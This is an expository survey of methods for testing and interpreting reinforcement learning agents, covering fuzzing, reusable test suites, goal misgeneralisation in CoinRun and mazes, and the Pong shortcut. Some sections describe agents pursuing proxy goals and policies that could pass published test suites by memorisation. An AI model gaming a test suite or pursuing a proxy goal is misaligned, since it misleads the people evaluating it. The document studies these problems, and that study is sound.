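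Gross and colleagues tested a trained Mountain Car policy with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's gradients to choose the direction of each small change to the input. The action changed mostly in states near the start of the episode or on the left side of the valley, where the car builds up momentum. The linear example suggests that the action changed near the start because the car is barely moving then, so the choice of which way to accelerate is close.

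But a different action doesn't always make an episode fail. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) forced a simulated self-driving car to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames, over 1,000 runs of 100 frames each. Changing the steering in one frame per run never caused a collision, and changing it in half of the frames caused one in only 11.5% of runs. The Mountain Car experiment shows where the policy's action changed, but not how often the car then failed to reach the top within its 200 steps.

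### Search-based testing

Testers usually run an agent on randomly generated configurations, according to *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023). Search-based testing treats choosing test cases as an optimisation problem and uses the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated it on a publicly available Lunar Lander policy. They kept the terrain fixed and varied only the initial push, which consists of two numbers between −1000 and 1000, one for each axis. A run failed if the craft crashed or left the screen. They compared three ways of choosing the push:

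- **Random testing** draws every push independently.
- **Evolutionary search** starts with random pushes and repeatedly selects those with the lowest returns as the basis for new ones.
- **Fuzzing** keeps a pool of pushes, alters them slightly, and favours those for which a small change has a large effect on the return.

The three searches found faults in different places. The evolutionary and fuzzing searches found specific clusters of faults, while random testing showed that the policy is especially unsafe when the push is downwards and to the right. The logs also showed that the policy fired its left engine more often in the evolutionary and fuzzing tests, and its main engine more often in the random tests.

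Much of this difference could come from the search methods. Random testing covers the square evenly, so it finds the most faults where failures are most common, and the share of runs that fail estimates the policy's failure rate. The other two searches concentrate on promising areas, so most of the faults they find can come from a single bad area. If one agent had 100 faults under fuzzing and another had 30 under random testing, we couldn't tell from those counts which was safer. Even if both were tested with the same search, the agent with 100 faults might have had more runs. Gross and colleagues don't give the number of runs for any of the three searches.

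Mazouni and Gotlieb had earlier tested a Lunar Lander policy from the same public collection, using 4 million evenly spaced pushes over the same range. About 0.5% of the runs failed, with a dense region of failures at the lower right. These results agree with the later random tests.

However, the two studies disagree about the search methods. Both used random testing and the same kind of fuzzing, but Mazouni and Gotlieb found similar numbers of faults with each method, spread in much the same way. At a failure rate of 0.5%, random testing would find only about 25 faults within their budget of 5,000 tests, so an apparent pattern could easily be due to chance. The studies may also have used different software versions.

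### Replicating MDPFuzz

The fuzzing search in Gimitest is a simplified version of MDPFuzz, which works like this:

1. Draw random starting states to form a pool, and measure the sensitivity of each.
2. Pick a state from the pool, with probability proportional to its sensitivity, and change it slightly.
3. Run the policy from the new state and record a fault if it crashes.
4. If it doesn't crash, add the new state to the pool if its return is lower than that of the state it came from, or if the run went through an unusual sequence of states.
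5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

Sensitivity is the change in return divided by the size of the change in the starting state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving one push by 10 units lowers the return from 240 to 180. Its sensitivity is 6. If moving a second push by 10 units lowers the return only from 240 to 238, its sensitivity is 0.2, and the first push is 30 times as likely to be picked.

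To decide whether a sequence of states is unusual, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density from earlier runs:

$$p(s_0,\dots,s_{M-1})=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the present one, and a low product means that earlier runs contained few sequences like this one. The formula relies on the Markov property. Two statistical models supply the densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states.

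Pang and colleagues tested five models for 12 hours each and found 598 crashing sequences in total. They reported that MDPFuzz found more faults with this "freshness" guidance than without it.

Mazouni and Gotlieb checked that claim and found serious bugs in the original code. In a task with several cooperating agents, the program stored references to the starting states instead of copies. The simulation changed those states as it ran, so the pool filled with final states. In a walking task, about 20% of the attempts to change a starting state had no effect. The version without freshness guidance existed for only one task, and it still spent time calculating freshness scores that it didn't use.

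With the bugs fixed, the simpler version found more faults in all of the four original tasks except CARLA, a driving simulator. Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave them 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. Both beat random testing on six tasks and matched it on Lunar Lander. The simpler version found at least as many faults as the full one on every task, with 33% more on CARLA and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Calculating freshness more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

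So the finding that fuzzing can expose faults held up, but the benefit of freshness guidance did not. Gross and colleagues cite this study to show Gimitest's value, but it is limited evidence because Mazouni and Gotlieb also worked on Gimitest and describe using it for only one of the seven tasks, cart-pole.

### Twelve hours or 5,000 tests

A budget set in hours favors fast methods, unlike one set in number of tests. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You et al., 2026) gave five fuzzing methods and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. It used an updated version of MDPFuzz and counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. This check is another way to rule out impossible test cases.

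These are some of the average results for a simulated two-legged walker:

| Method | Tests run | Crashes found | Crashes per 100 tests | Kinds of crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81 | 15.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56 | 16.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32 | 2.0 |

QDFuzz searches for crashes that differ in behaviour, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs that are too similar to earlier ones. The last column comes from grouping the crashes by the walker's movements.

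The method that finds the most crashes depends on whether testing is limited by time or by number of tests. MDPFuzz found the most in 12 hours, but if each method had run 5,000 tests at the same crash rates, QDFuzz would have found about 278 crashes, MDPFuzz 166 and random testing 90.

The counts are also a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses the policy has. Kang and colleagues treated two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path was different, so thousands of nearly identical falls can each count. MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes formed about 13 groups, fewer than random testing produced. On CARLA, MDPFuzz again found the most crashes, but they formed only two groups, compared with about six for random testing.

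Different methods also found almost entirely different starting states that led to crashes, so a policy that passes one method's tests may fail many of another's. Comparing two agents by their faults would require at least the same search method, budget, failure criterion and range of starting states for both.

### What Gimitest doesn't settle

Gimitest makes it easier to hold those conditions constant, but users still have to choose them, so two teams could both use it and report results that can't be compared. The experiments in the Gimitest paper demonstrate its features and don't establish which testing method is best. One experiment used the language model GPT-4 to write tests from cart-pole's source code, varying quantities such as gravity and pole length. Gross and colleagues conclude only that this kind of automation is possible.

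Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, which limits its use for large searches. Gross and colleagues also haven't studied environments that depend on outside simulators such as CARLA. Efficient testing matters most in those environments because each run is slow. In Kang and colleagues' study, random testing completed about 445,000 runs on the walker in 12 hours but only about 2,400 on CARLA.

A policy that passes many tests may still fail in an untested state, whereas the formal checks on VIPER's trees covered every permitted start. But a failure that Gimitest finds is easy to save. For Lunar Lander, it consists of two numbers and a fixed landscape, which a tester could also use to test a different agent.

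## Test cases that can be reused on other agents

A tester can run one agent's saved failures on a second agent, but comparing the two agents' scores would be unfair. Suppose a search finds 100 starting states in which agent A crashes, and agent B then crashes in only 30 of them. A fails every case because the search kept only the states where A had failed. A search for B's failures might have given the opposite result, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove this selection bias.

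Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) measured how large the bias toward one policy's weaknesses can be in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran MDPFuzz on their best policy in each of four small arcade games, then tested 20 other strong policies on the cases where it failed. In Space Invaders the other policies failed about 88% of the time, so most of the cases were hard in general. The failure rate in Breakout was only about 24%, so those cases mostly exposed weaknesses of the first policy.

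Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS) uses a group of policies to select test cases that can be reused on other agents. It can filter the output of any testing method or guide the search for cases from the start.

### Scoring a case with several policies

In MPTCS, a test case is a game state plus a key for the random-number generator. The key fixes every later chance event, and each policy always takes its most probable action, so every run is repeatable. A run counts as a failure if the game ends within ten steps.

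The method runs all $m$ selecting policies on each candidate case $x$. If $O(x,\pi)$ is 1 when policy $\pi$ fails and 0 when it passes, the difficulty score is

$$\mathrm{difficulty}(x,\Pi)=\mathbf{1}\{\exists\,\pi\in\Pi: O(x,\pi)=0\}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}O(x,\pi_j).$$

The sum gives the share of policies that fail. The first factor is 1 if at least one policy passes and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical Breakout state, the ball is about to reach the bottom and the paddle is two columns away. If three of five policies miss the ball and two catch it, the score is $1\times 3/5=0.6$. If only one catches it, the score is 0.8, the highest possible with five policies. If all five miss, the score is 0, because there is no evidence that the ball can be caught.

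Requiring that at least one selecting policy solve each case keeps impossible cases out of the suite. In Space Invaders, only about 38% of MDPFuzz's failures were confirmed as solvable this way, compared with 89% in Seaquest. Because the selecting policies were strong, Betten and his co-authors suspect that many of the others are impossible. But the rule also rejects any solvable case that defeats every selecting policy, so the suite can miss weaknesses that those policies share, which a general test suite should expose.

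A pass is weak evidence too. A policy that survives for ten steps passes even if it is bound to lose on the twelfth.

### Results for policies outside the selecting set

The four games were Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, in compact versions from the MinAtar collection. For each game, the researchers trained more than 100 policies with PPO for 200 million steps each and ranked them by average return. They assigned the ranked policies alternately to the selecting set and an evaluation set, starting with the best policy in the selecting set. In the main experiment, they used 15 policies to select the test cases and tested 20 others on them.

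The candidates came from MDPFuzz, which supplied at least 20,000 failures of a single policy, and from an evolutionary search that altered cases already in the suite, favouring those with high difficulty scores. The baseline in each comparison was a suite of solvable failures of one policy from the same source.

| Game | Evaluation policies' failure rate on one policy's MDPFuzz failures | Increase with MPTCS, MDPFuzz cases | Increase with MPTCS, evolved cases |
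| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 42% | about 5 points | about 23 points |
| Breakout | 24% | about 17 points | about 15 points |
| Seaquest | 50% | about 10 points | about 14 points |
| Space Invaders | 88% | about 6 points | about 6 points |

Selecting test cases with several policies made the suite harder for the evaluation policies, which were not used for selection, in all eight comparisons. The evaluation policies failed the evolved cases about 92% of the time in Seaquest and 94% in Space Invaders. The highest possible score with 15 policies is 14/15, or 93%, so nearly all the difficulty carried over to the evaluation policies in those two games. However, these figures are averages over whole suites, so they don't show how accurately a single case's score predicts the share of evaluation policies that will fail it.

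### How many policies are enough?

The researchers also repeated the evolutionary search with 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15 and 20 selecting policies. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of policies, because each policy has to run every candidate. A search with 1,000 generations of 200 candidates needs a million runs with five policies and four million with 20.

Each additional policy helps less than the last. With $m$ policies, the highest possible score is $(m-1)/m$, so adding one more raises it by $1/(m(m+1))$. Going from two policies to three adds 0.17, while going from 15 to 16 adds only 0.004. Failure rates in the evaluation set levelled off similarly.

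Test suites built with two policies weren't reliably better than those built with one. With two, any case that one policy fails and the other passes gets the top score of 0.5, so the suite is little more than a list of avoidable failures of single policies. The single-policy baseline also benefited from the use of 19 other policies to check whether its cases were solvable.

None of this includes the effort of training the policies used to select the test cases. Betten and colleagues suggest releasing sets of strong policies with the test suites, so that other teams wouldn't have to train their own.

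### A grid to keep the cases different

A suite chosen only for difficulty could consist of thousands of near-copies of one hard situation. To prevent this, MPTCS borrows from quality-diversity algorithms, which search for a collection of good but different solutions. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues) uses the same family of algorithms to find varied failures of a single policy.

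MPTCS places each test case on a two-dimensional grid. One axis measures how much the observations vary when the selecting policies play from the case's starting state, as a sign of how many different ways they handle it. The other measures how confident the policies are about which action to take in that state, based on how evenly they spread probability over the actions. Each cell holds one case, which is replaced only by a case with a higher difficulty score. Near-copies usually fall in the same cell, so at most one of them is kept.

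The researchers compared this grid with a suite of the 2,500 highest-scoring cases. In Space Invaders, the number of distinct observations per case rose from 2.3 without the grid to about 31 with it. It rose by roughly 40% in Asterix and Seaquest but fell slightly in Breakout, the simplest of the games.

Without a grid, the Asterix suite makes one policy look far better than the rest, perhaps because of a single manoeuvre that it happened to learn. The 20 evaluation policies failed 95% of the time on the 2,500 hardest cases, and one policy accounted for 91% of the passes. That policy therefore passed about nine cases in ten, while the other 19 passed about one in 200 on average. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

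### An earlier approach: boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

Testers can also find test cases without a trained policy. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) did this for Super Mario Bros. by searching the game for a solution.

The depth-first search tries an action, continues from the resulting state, and backtracks whenever Mario dies. For example, if running at the edge of a pit kills Mario, the search backs up and tries jumping instead. It continues until it reaches the end of the level. The successful path is called the reference trace, and the points on it where the search had to back out of a fatal branch are called boundary states.

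If the game is partly random, the search has to repeat each action to see all its possible results. To observe a result of probability $p$ with confidence $c$, it needs

$$\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions. For a probability of 0.1 and a confidence of 90%, that comes to 22.

A safety test replays the reference trace up to a boundary state, then lets the agent play for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. In addition to this simple suite, a second suite starts the agent a few steps before or after each boundary state. A third replaces the last $k$ actions before the boundary with every possible combination of actions, so five actions and $k=2$ give 25 versions of each case.

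The three tested agents had different sets of available actions, and each was trained for 80,000 episodes. Every agent failed some tests in every suite. On the simple suite, the agent with only two actions (running and jumping to the right) failed about 10% of the time, and the agent with the most actions failed about 38%. The tests near the boundaries also exposed failures that the simple suite missed.

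For performance testing, the researchers evolved the reference trace into a varied set of action sequences that earned high rewards and reached new states. They replayed part of a sequence, let the agent finish the level, and compared its total reward with that of the original sequence. In tests that started early in the level, only the fully trained two-action agent earned more than the sequences. After 20,000 training episodes, no agent came close to matching the sequences' rewards.

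Agents with higher rewards usually failed fewer safety tests (a correlation of −0.7). However, among the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

This approach avoids a major limitation of MPTCS. The reference trace shows how to survive from each boundary state, so each test case is known to be solvable even if every trained agent fails it. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took days on a cluster.

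However, the suite covers only states on or near one path. That path used the same two actions as the best-performing agent, so the test situations may simply have been more familiar to that agent. The performance tests are even harder to compare across agents, because the researchers evolved separate sequences for each set of actions. Searching for a full solution may also be impractical in longer or more random games.

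### Starting states that bring out varied behaviour

One might also want to compare behavior other than failures. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon et al., 2025) describes REACT, a method that searches for a small set of starting states that make one policy behave in as many different ways as possible. The aim is to give a person about ten episodes to watch that reveal more than a typical run would.

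REACT evolves a population of starting positions, usually for 40 generations. The fitness of an episode $\tau$, given the set of other episodes $\mathcal{T}$, is

$$F(\tau,\mathcal{T})=D_g(\tau,\mathcal{T})+\min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\left\|\begin{pmatrix}D_l(\tau)\\ C(\tau)\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}D_l(t)\\ C(t)\end{pmatrix}\right\|_2 .$$

Here $D_g$ is the distance from the path of $\tau$ to the nearest other path, the coverage $D_l$ is the share of possible positions that the agent visits, and the confidence $C$ is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions taken. An episode scores well if it follows an unusual path, or if its coverage and confidence differ from those of every other episode.

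Altmann and colleagues judged the results mainly by how much the returns varied within a set. They call this measure "fidelity", but it has nothing to do with how closely a copy matches its source. Higher scores mean more variation:

| Policy | REACT | Direct search for varied returns | Random starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty grid | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Grid with holes | 2.13 | 0.29 | 1.49 |
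| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT did well with policies that were still unreliable, but random starts gave more variation for the two better-trained robot arms. The last arm reached its target from almost anywhere, so its returns hardly varied. REACT's episodes covered more of the space around that arm than random ones did, but a measure based on returns can't show this. The study didn't test whether people understood a policy better after watching the episodes.

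REACT's starting states, much like a fuzzer's failures, are specific to the policy that produced them. To compare two agents, one could run REACT on each and then test both from the combined set of starting states.

### How neutral is a policy-neutral suite?

MPTCS uses several policies to select test cases, but the suite still depends on which policies are used. In Betten's experiments, the selecting and evaluation policies were trained with the same algorithm and script for the same number of steps, so the results show only that the difficulty carries over to similarly trained policies. An agent trained with DQN, or a decision tree extracted from one, might fail in states that every PPO policy handles easily. Those states would score 0 and probably never enter the suite.

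Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took four sets of test questions and removed those that were easy for a chosen language model, repeating this with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models generally left questions that were harder for all the tested models, but their ranking changed with the choice of filter. Models built on the same base as the filter did disproportionately badly. MPTCS should be less affected because it doesn't rely on one policy, but 15 policies of the same kind may still share weaknesses.

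Phang's results also show that a very hard test can rank models poorly. On one set of questions, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the strongest filtering, none scored above 45%, and their scores were so close that a few questions could change the ranking.

The difficulty score has a similar problem. If $k$ of $m$ policies fail a case, the case distinguishes $k(m-k)$ pairs of policies. With 15 policies, a case that 14 fail gets the highest score but distinguishes only 14 of the 105 pairs, while a case that seven fail distinguishes 56. The first case is more useful for finding common weaknesses and the second for ranking agents, so one published suite may not serve both purposes well.

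Held-out policies can reveal some of this bias. A stricter experiment than Betten's would select cases using PPO policies and evaluate DQN policies on them, then do the reverse. If the order of two agents changed depending on which policies were used for selection, the suite wouldn't be a sound basis for ranking them. But held-out policies can't recover cases that were discarded during selection. Recovering those requires going back to the original pool with new policies or finding solutions by search as Tappler and colleagues did.

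### Training on a published suite

Once a suite is public, developers can also train on it, deliberately or not. Retraining on discovered failures is a normal way to improve a policy, and Mazouni and Gotlieb list it among the uses evaluated in the MDPFuzz paper.

Records from testing one agent can be useful for training another. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent's episodes during safety testing and trained a second agent on those recordings alone. They then searched for starting states where the second agent earned more reward than the first. With their best training method, they found an average of 2,518 such states per environment across five simulated control tasks. Even a tiny advantage counted, so the number doesn't show how much better the second agent was. The study also didn't test whether an agent can do well on a published suite without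 improving elsewhere.

MPTCS cases seem especially easy to memorise. The state and the random key determine everything that happens, so an agent could pass a case by learning one sequence of ten actions. In games with chance events, changing the key while keeping the state would be an easy first check for memorisation.

A better check is to keep some cases private or generate new ones by the same procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retraining cuts an agent's failure rate from 60% to 5% on the published suite, but only from 60% to 50% on fresh cases. Most of the improvement is specific to the published cases. Earlier agents would need to be run on the fresh cases too, which is easy if their policies are still available.

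New test cases selected with the same policies would miss the same faults, though, and use the same definition of failure. In Asterix, the player is supposed to collect gold while avoiding enemies. An agent that had learned only to avoid enemies could pass every case, old or new, without collecting any gold, because passing only requires surviving for ten steps.

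## Agents with a known wrong goal as a check on extraction

The Asterix agent ignores gold, but a readable copy of it might not reveal this flaw. If a tree extracted from an unfamiliar network shows nothing odd, the network may be sound, or the extraction may have missed a problem. We can only tell which if we already know whether the network has a flaw, for example because someone designed its training to produce one. We don't know this for most trained agents.

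A fair check also needs similar agents without the flaw. A method that reported a wrong goal in every agent would be right about all of ten flawed agents, but only half the time if ten sound agents were added.

The best-studied flaw of this kind is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it on purpose in several games.

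### Coins, cheese and keys

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels, so it couldn't memorise a route, but on all of them the intended goal, "get the coin", brought the same reward as a proxy goal, "move right".

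The other games worked in much the same way:

| Game | Training | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | The agent generally ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the corner |
| Maze with two objects | Reward at a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
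| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The yellow gem is the wrong choice only if the designer cared about shape and not colour, which the training never specified.

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained CoinRun agent missed the coin less often than this estimate, which suggests it wasn't completely indifferent to coins. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures.

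The CoinRun agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates the value of each state during training. The critic gave high values to states near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies, so an extraction method that weights states by a critic's values could emphasise the wrong states.

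An agent that falls into a pit on a new level has also failed, but it hasn't pursued a wrong goal. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. The first assumes the agent is heading for some goal, and the second assumes it follows a fixed rule with no goal. They define goal misgeneralisation as a case where the reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable. On artificial paths through a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

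### Why perfect fidelity can't identify the goal

An invented example shows the difficulty for extraction. A mouse stands at a junction with a left arm and a right arm. Cheese and a lamp are each placed in one of the arms, and in training they are always in the same one.

| State | Cheese | Lamp | Occurs in training | Cheese-follower goes | Lamp-follower goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
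| 1 | Left | Left | Yes | Left | Left |
| 2 | Right | Right | Yes | Right | Right |
| 3 | Left | Right | No | Left | Right |
| 4 | Right | Left | No | Right | Left |

Suppose we record one of these agents in training and fit a tree to its actions. The tree needs a single test, and "is the cheese on the left?" separates the recorded actions exactly as well as "is the lamp on the left?". The fitting algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily, so either source could end up with either tree:

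| Source | Tree's test | Fidelity in states 1 and 2 | Fidelity in states 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese-follower | Cheese | 100% | 100% |
| Cheese-follower | Lamp | 100% | 0% |
| Lamp-follower | Cheese | 100% | 0% |
| Lamp-follower | Lamp | 100% | 100% |

A reader would find a tree that tests for cheese reassuring, but in the third row it would be wrong about the agent in every state where the agent's actual goal and the cheese call for different actions.

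The same holds for any policy class. Let $\pi_G$ be a source that follows the goal, $\pi_P$ one that follows the proxy, and $\hat\pi$ any copy. The copy's fidelity to the two sources can differ only through states where the sources themselves act differently, so

$$\big|F_d(\hat\pi,\pi_G)-F_d(\hat\pi,\pi_P)\big|\le \Pr_{s\sim d}\big[\pi_G(s)\neq\pi_P(s)\big].$$

If the sources agree in every training state, the right-hand side is zero. If they disagree in 2% of training states, a perfect copy of the lamp-follower still has 98% fidelity to the cheese-follower, and a small tree could easily lose two points of fidelity for other reasons.

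DAgger doesn't help in this example because the environment produces only states 1 and 2, whichever policy is in control. VIPER's weights can only change the proportions of these two states.

Querying the source in the altered states helps, but here the tester has to query both. Four deterministic policies fit the training data: follow the cheese, follow the lamp, go left whenever the two disagree, and go right whenever they disagree. If the source goes left in state 3, it may be following the cheese or going left on every disagreement, and only its action in state 4 can show which. With four actions and ten states that training never reached, over a million policies would fit, so in practice a tester has to choose the altered states carefully.

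### Choosing the altered states

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which environments can tell a goal from a proxy. A level $\theta$ (one particular maze, say) is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy reward $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the true reward $R$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

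A level is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Moving the cheese doesn't always make a level distinguishing. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the same moves are optimal for both goals until the mouse reaches it. The useful states are junctions where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Similarly, in CoinRun, a coin on a side platform is a better test than one the agent can hardly avoid.

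The same work explains why ordinary training can leave such flaws in place. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let a share $\alpha$ of the training levels be distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can produce that agent. The theorem shows only that the flaw is possible, since it doesn't model which goals are easier for a network to learn.

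A tester who doesn't know what the proxy is could pick altered states for checking a copy by searching for high regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train agents against an adversary that searches for levels with high regret. In their grid worlds, this training led to goal misgeneralisation less often than training on randomly drawn levels, but didn't always prevent it. The search requires a reward that is still correct in unusual levels and an estimate of the best return there.

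### Eleven channels in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During the agent's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which turn the image of the maze into stacks of grids called channels.

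The first analysis covered the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes, each with a junction where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, so saying that this agent has the wrong goal is too simple. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". A good extracted policy should therefore go for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. We need to compare it with the agent's actual choices in the altered mazes, because a decision tree that always heads for the corner would also fit the label "misgeneralises".

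About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. In 11 of them, high values appeared at the location of the cheese. To check that the network used these values, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze but replaced the contents of the 11 channels with those from another maze. The swap changed the most probable action at the junction in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is the control, and because it isn't zero, the channels must also carry a little information about other things.

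The researchers could also steer the agent. Setting one value in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 values at that point in the network, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese. Places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese and averaged the agent's probability of making each correct move towards a chosen square. On 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must track it too.

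These experiments are stronger evidence than agreement on recorded states. In training, the cheese and the top right corner go together, so a record of the agent moving up and right supports "it goes to the cheese" as much as "it goes to the corner". The swap changes the cheese signal while the maze stays the same. If the network had not used that signal, its action would not have changed, and the claim would have failed the test. However, an edited network may be in a condition that never arises without editing. This concern applies more to the value of 5.5, which the researchers tuned by hand, than to the swap, which took every value from a real maze.

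Moving the cheese in the maze is also an intervention, and it doesn't require finding anything inside the network. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this on a maze agent from the same collection. With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with over 80% probability. With cheese in the bottom left corner, it moved right with 69% probability. Each result comes from a single maze, so it illustrates the bias but doesn't measure how common it is. An extracted tree could be tested on such mazes by comparing its action with the agent's.

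### The Pong shortcut

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in Pong that nobody planted. The opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a slight delay, and the correlation between the two heights was 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

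The researchers found this with SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which choose an action in steps that a person can inspect:

1. List the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties.
2. Compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. Choose an action from these quantities with a small network trained by PPO.
4. Replace the network with a decision tree extracted by VIPER.

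The Pong tree based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

The tree's reliance on the opponent's position doesn't by itself prove that the network relied on it too. The positions of the ball and the opponent have a correlation of 99.6%, so a tree that splits on the opponent's position can copy a ball-following network almost perfectly. Delfosse and colleagues proved the network's reliance by changing the game. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary agents that work from the screen image.

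The agents also performed worse against a "lazy" opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball. This opponent is easier to beat and its paddle stays visible, so neither a harder game nor confusion over a missing paddle can explain the drop.

TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a short summary of this work, describes the agents' original score as perfect. In the paper itself, the agents that work from the screen averaged 20.9 out of 21 on an older version of the game and 16.4 on the newer version used in the main experiments. Both scores are above the human average of 14.6, and the shortcut can't be detected from either. Importance maps didn't help much either, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

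To remove the shortcut, the researchers took the opponent out of the list of objects and retrained the agent. The retrained agent could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. In normal Pong, its average return was 17.5, against 17.2 for the agent with the shortcut, so comparing returns there would not have distinguished the two.

Delfosse and colleagues also found agents in the game Kangaroo that stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the baby. Here the reward is at fault, because punching monkeys earns more points. The behaviour shows up in ordinary play, so a tree fitted to ordinary states can reveal it without any altered ones, which makes Kangaroo an easier test of extraction than Pong.

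### Games that testers can edit

All of these checks require the tester to change one thing in the environment and leave the rest alone. The standard Atari collection makes this difficult because it emulates the original games, whose source code isn't public. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote some of the games from scratch in *Toybox* so that a tester can stop a game at any moment, export its state, alter it and continue.

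Foley and colleagues tested the popular belief that good Breakout agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the bricks to bounce the ball along the ceiling, and rejected it for the two trained agents they studied. They set up boards with a tunnel complete except for one brick, in each possible position, and measured how long each agent took to remove it. An agent that exploits tunnels should finish any of them quickly. Instead, one agent kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen and the other to the centre column, wherever the tunnel was. Both agents coped well with launch angles they might never have seen in training, so unfamiliar states alone don't explain the result.

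A rewritten game may differ slightly from the original. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) instead keep the original games and overwrite their memory as they run. For the lazy Pong opponent, their tool HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, the tool resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. HackAtari has more than 224 such variations across more than 33 games.

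Most of the variations are meant to make the game easier, much as metamorphic testing compares a starting state with an easier one. Blüml and colleagues tested whether the variations were easier for people by having about 130 participants practise one of 15 games and then play a variation of it. Participants did better in the variation than in the original for 13 of the 15 games. Agents mostly did worse, and even IMPALA, one of the most robust, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. SCoBots with decision trees lost the least, about 20% overall.

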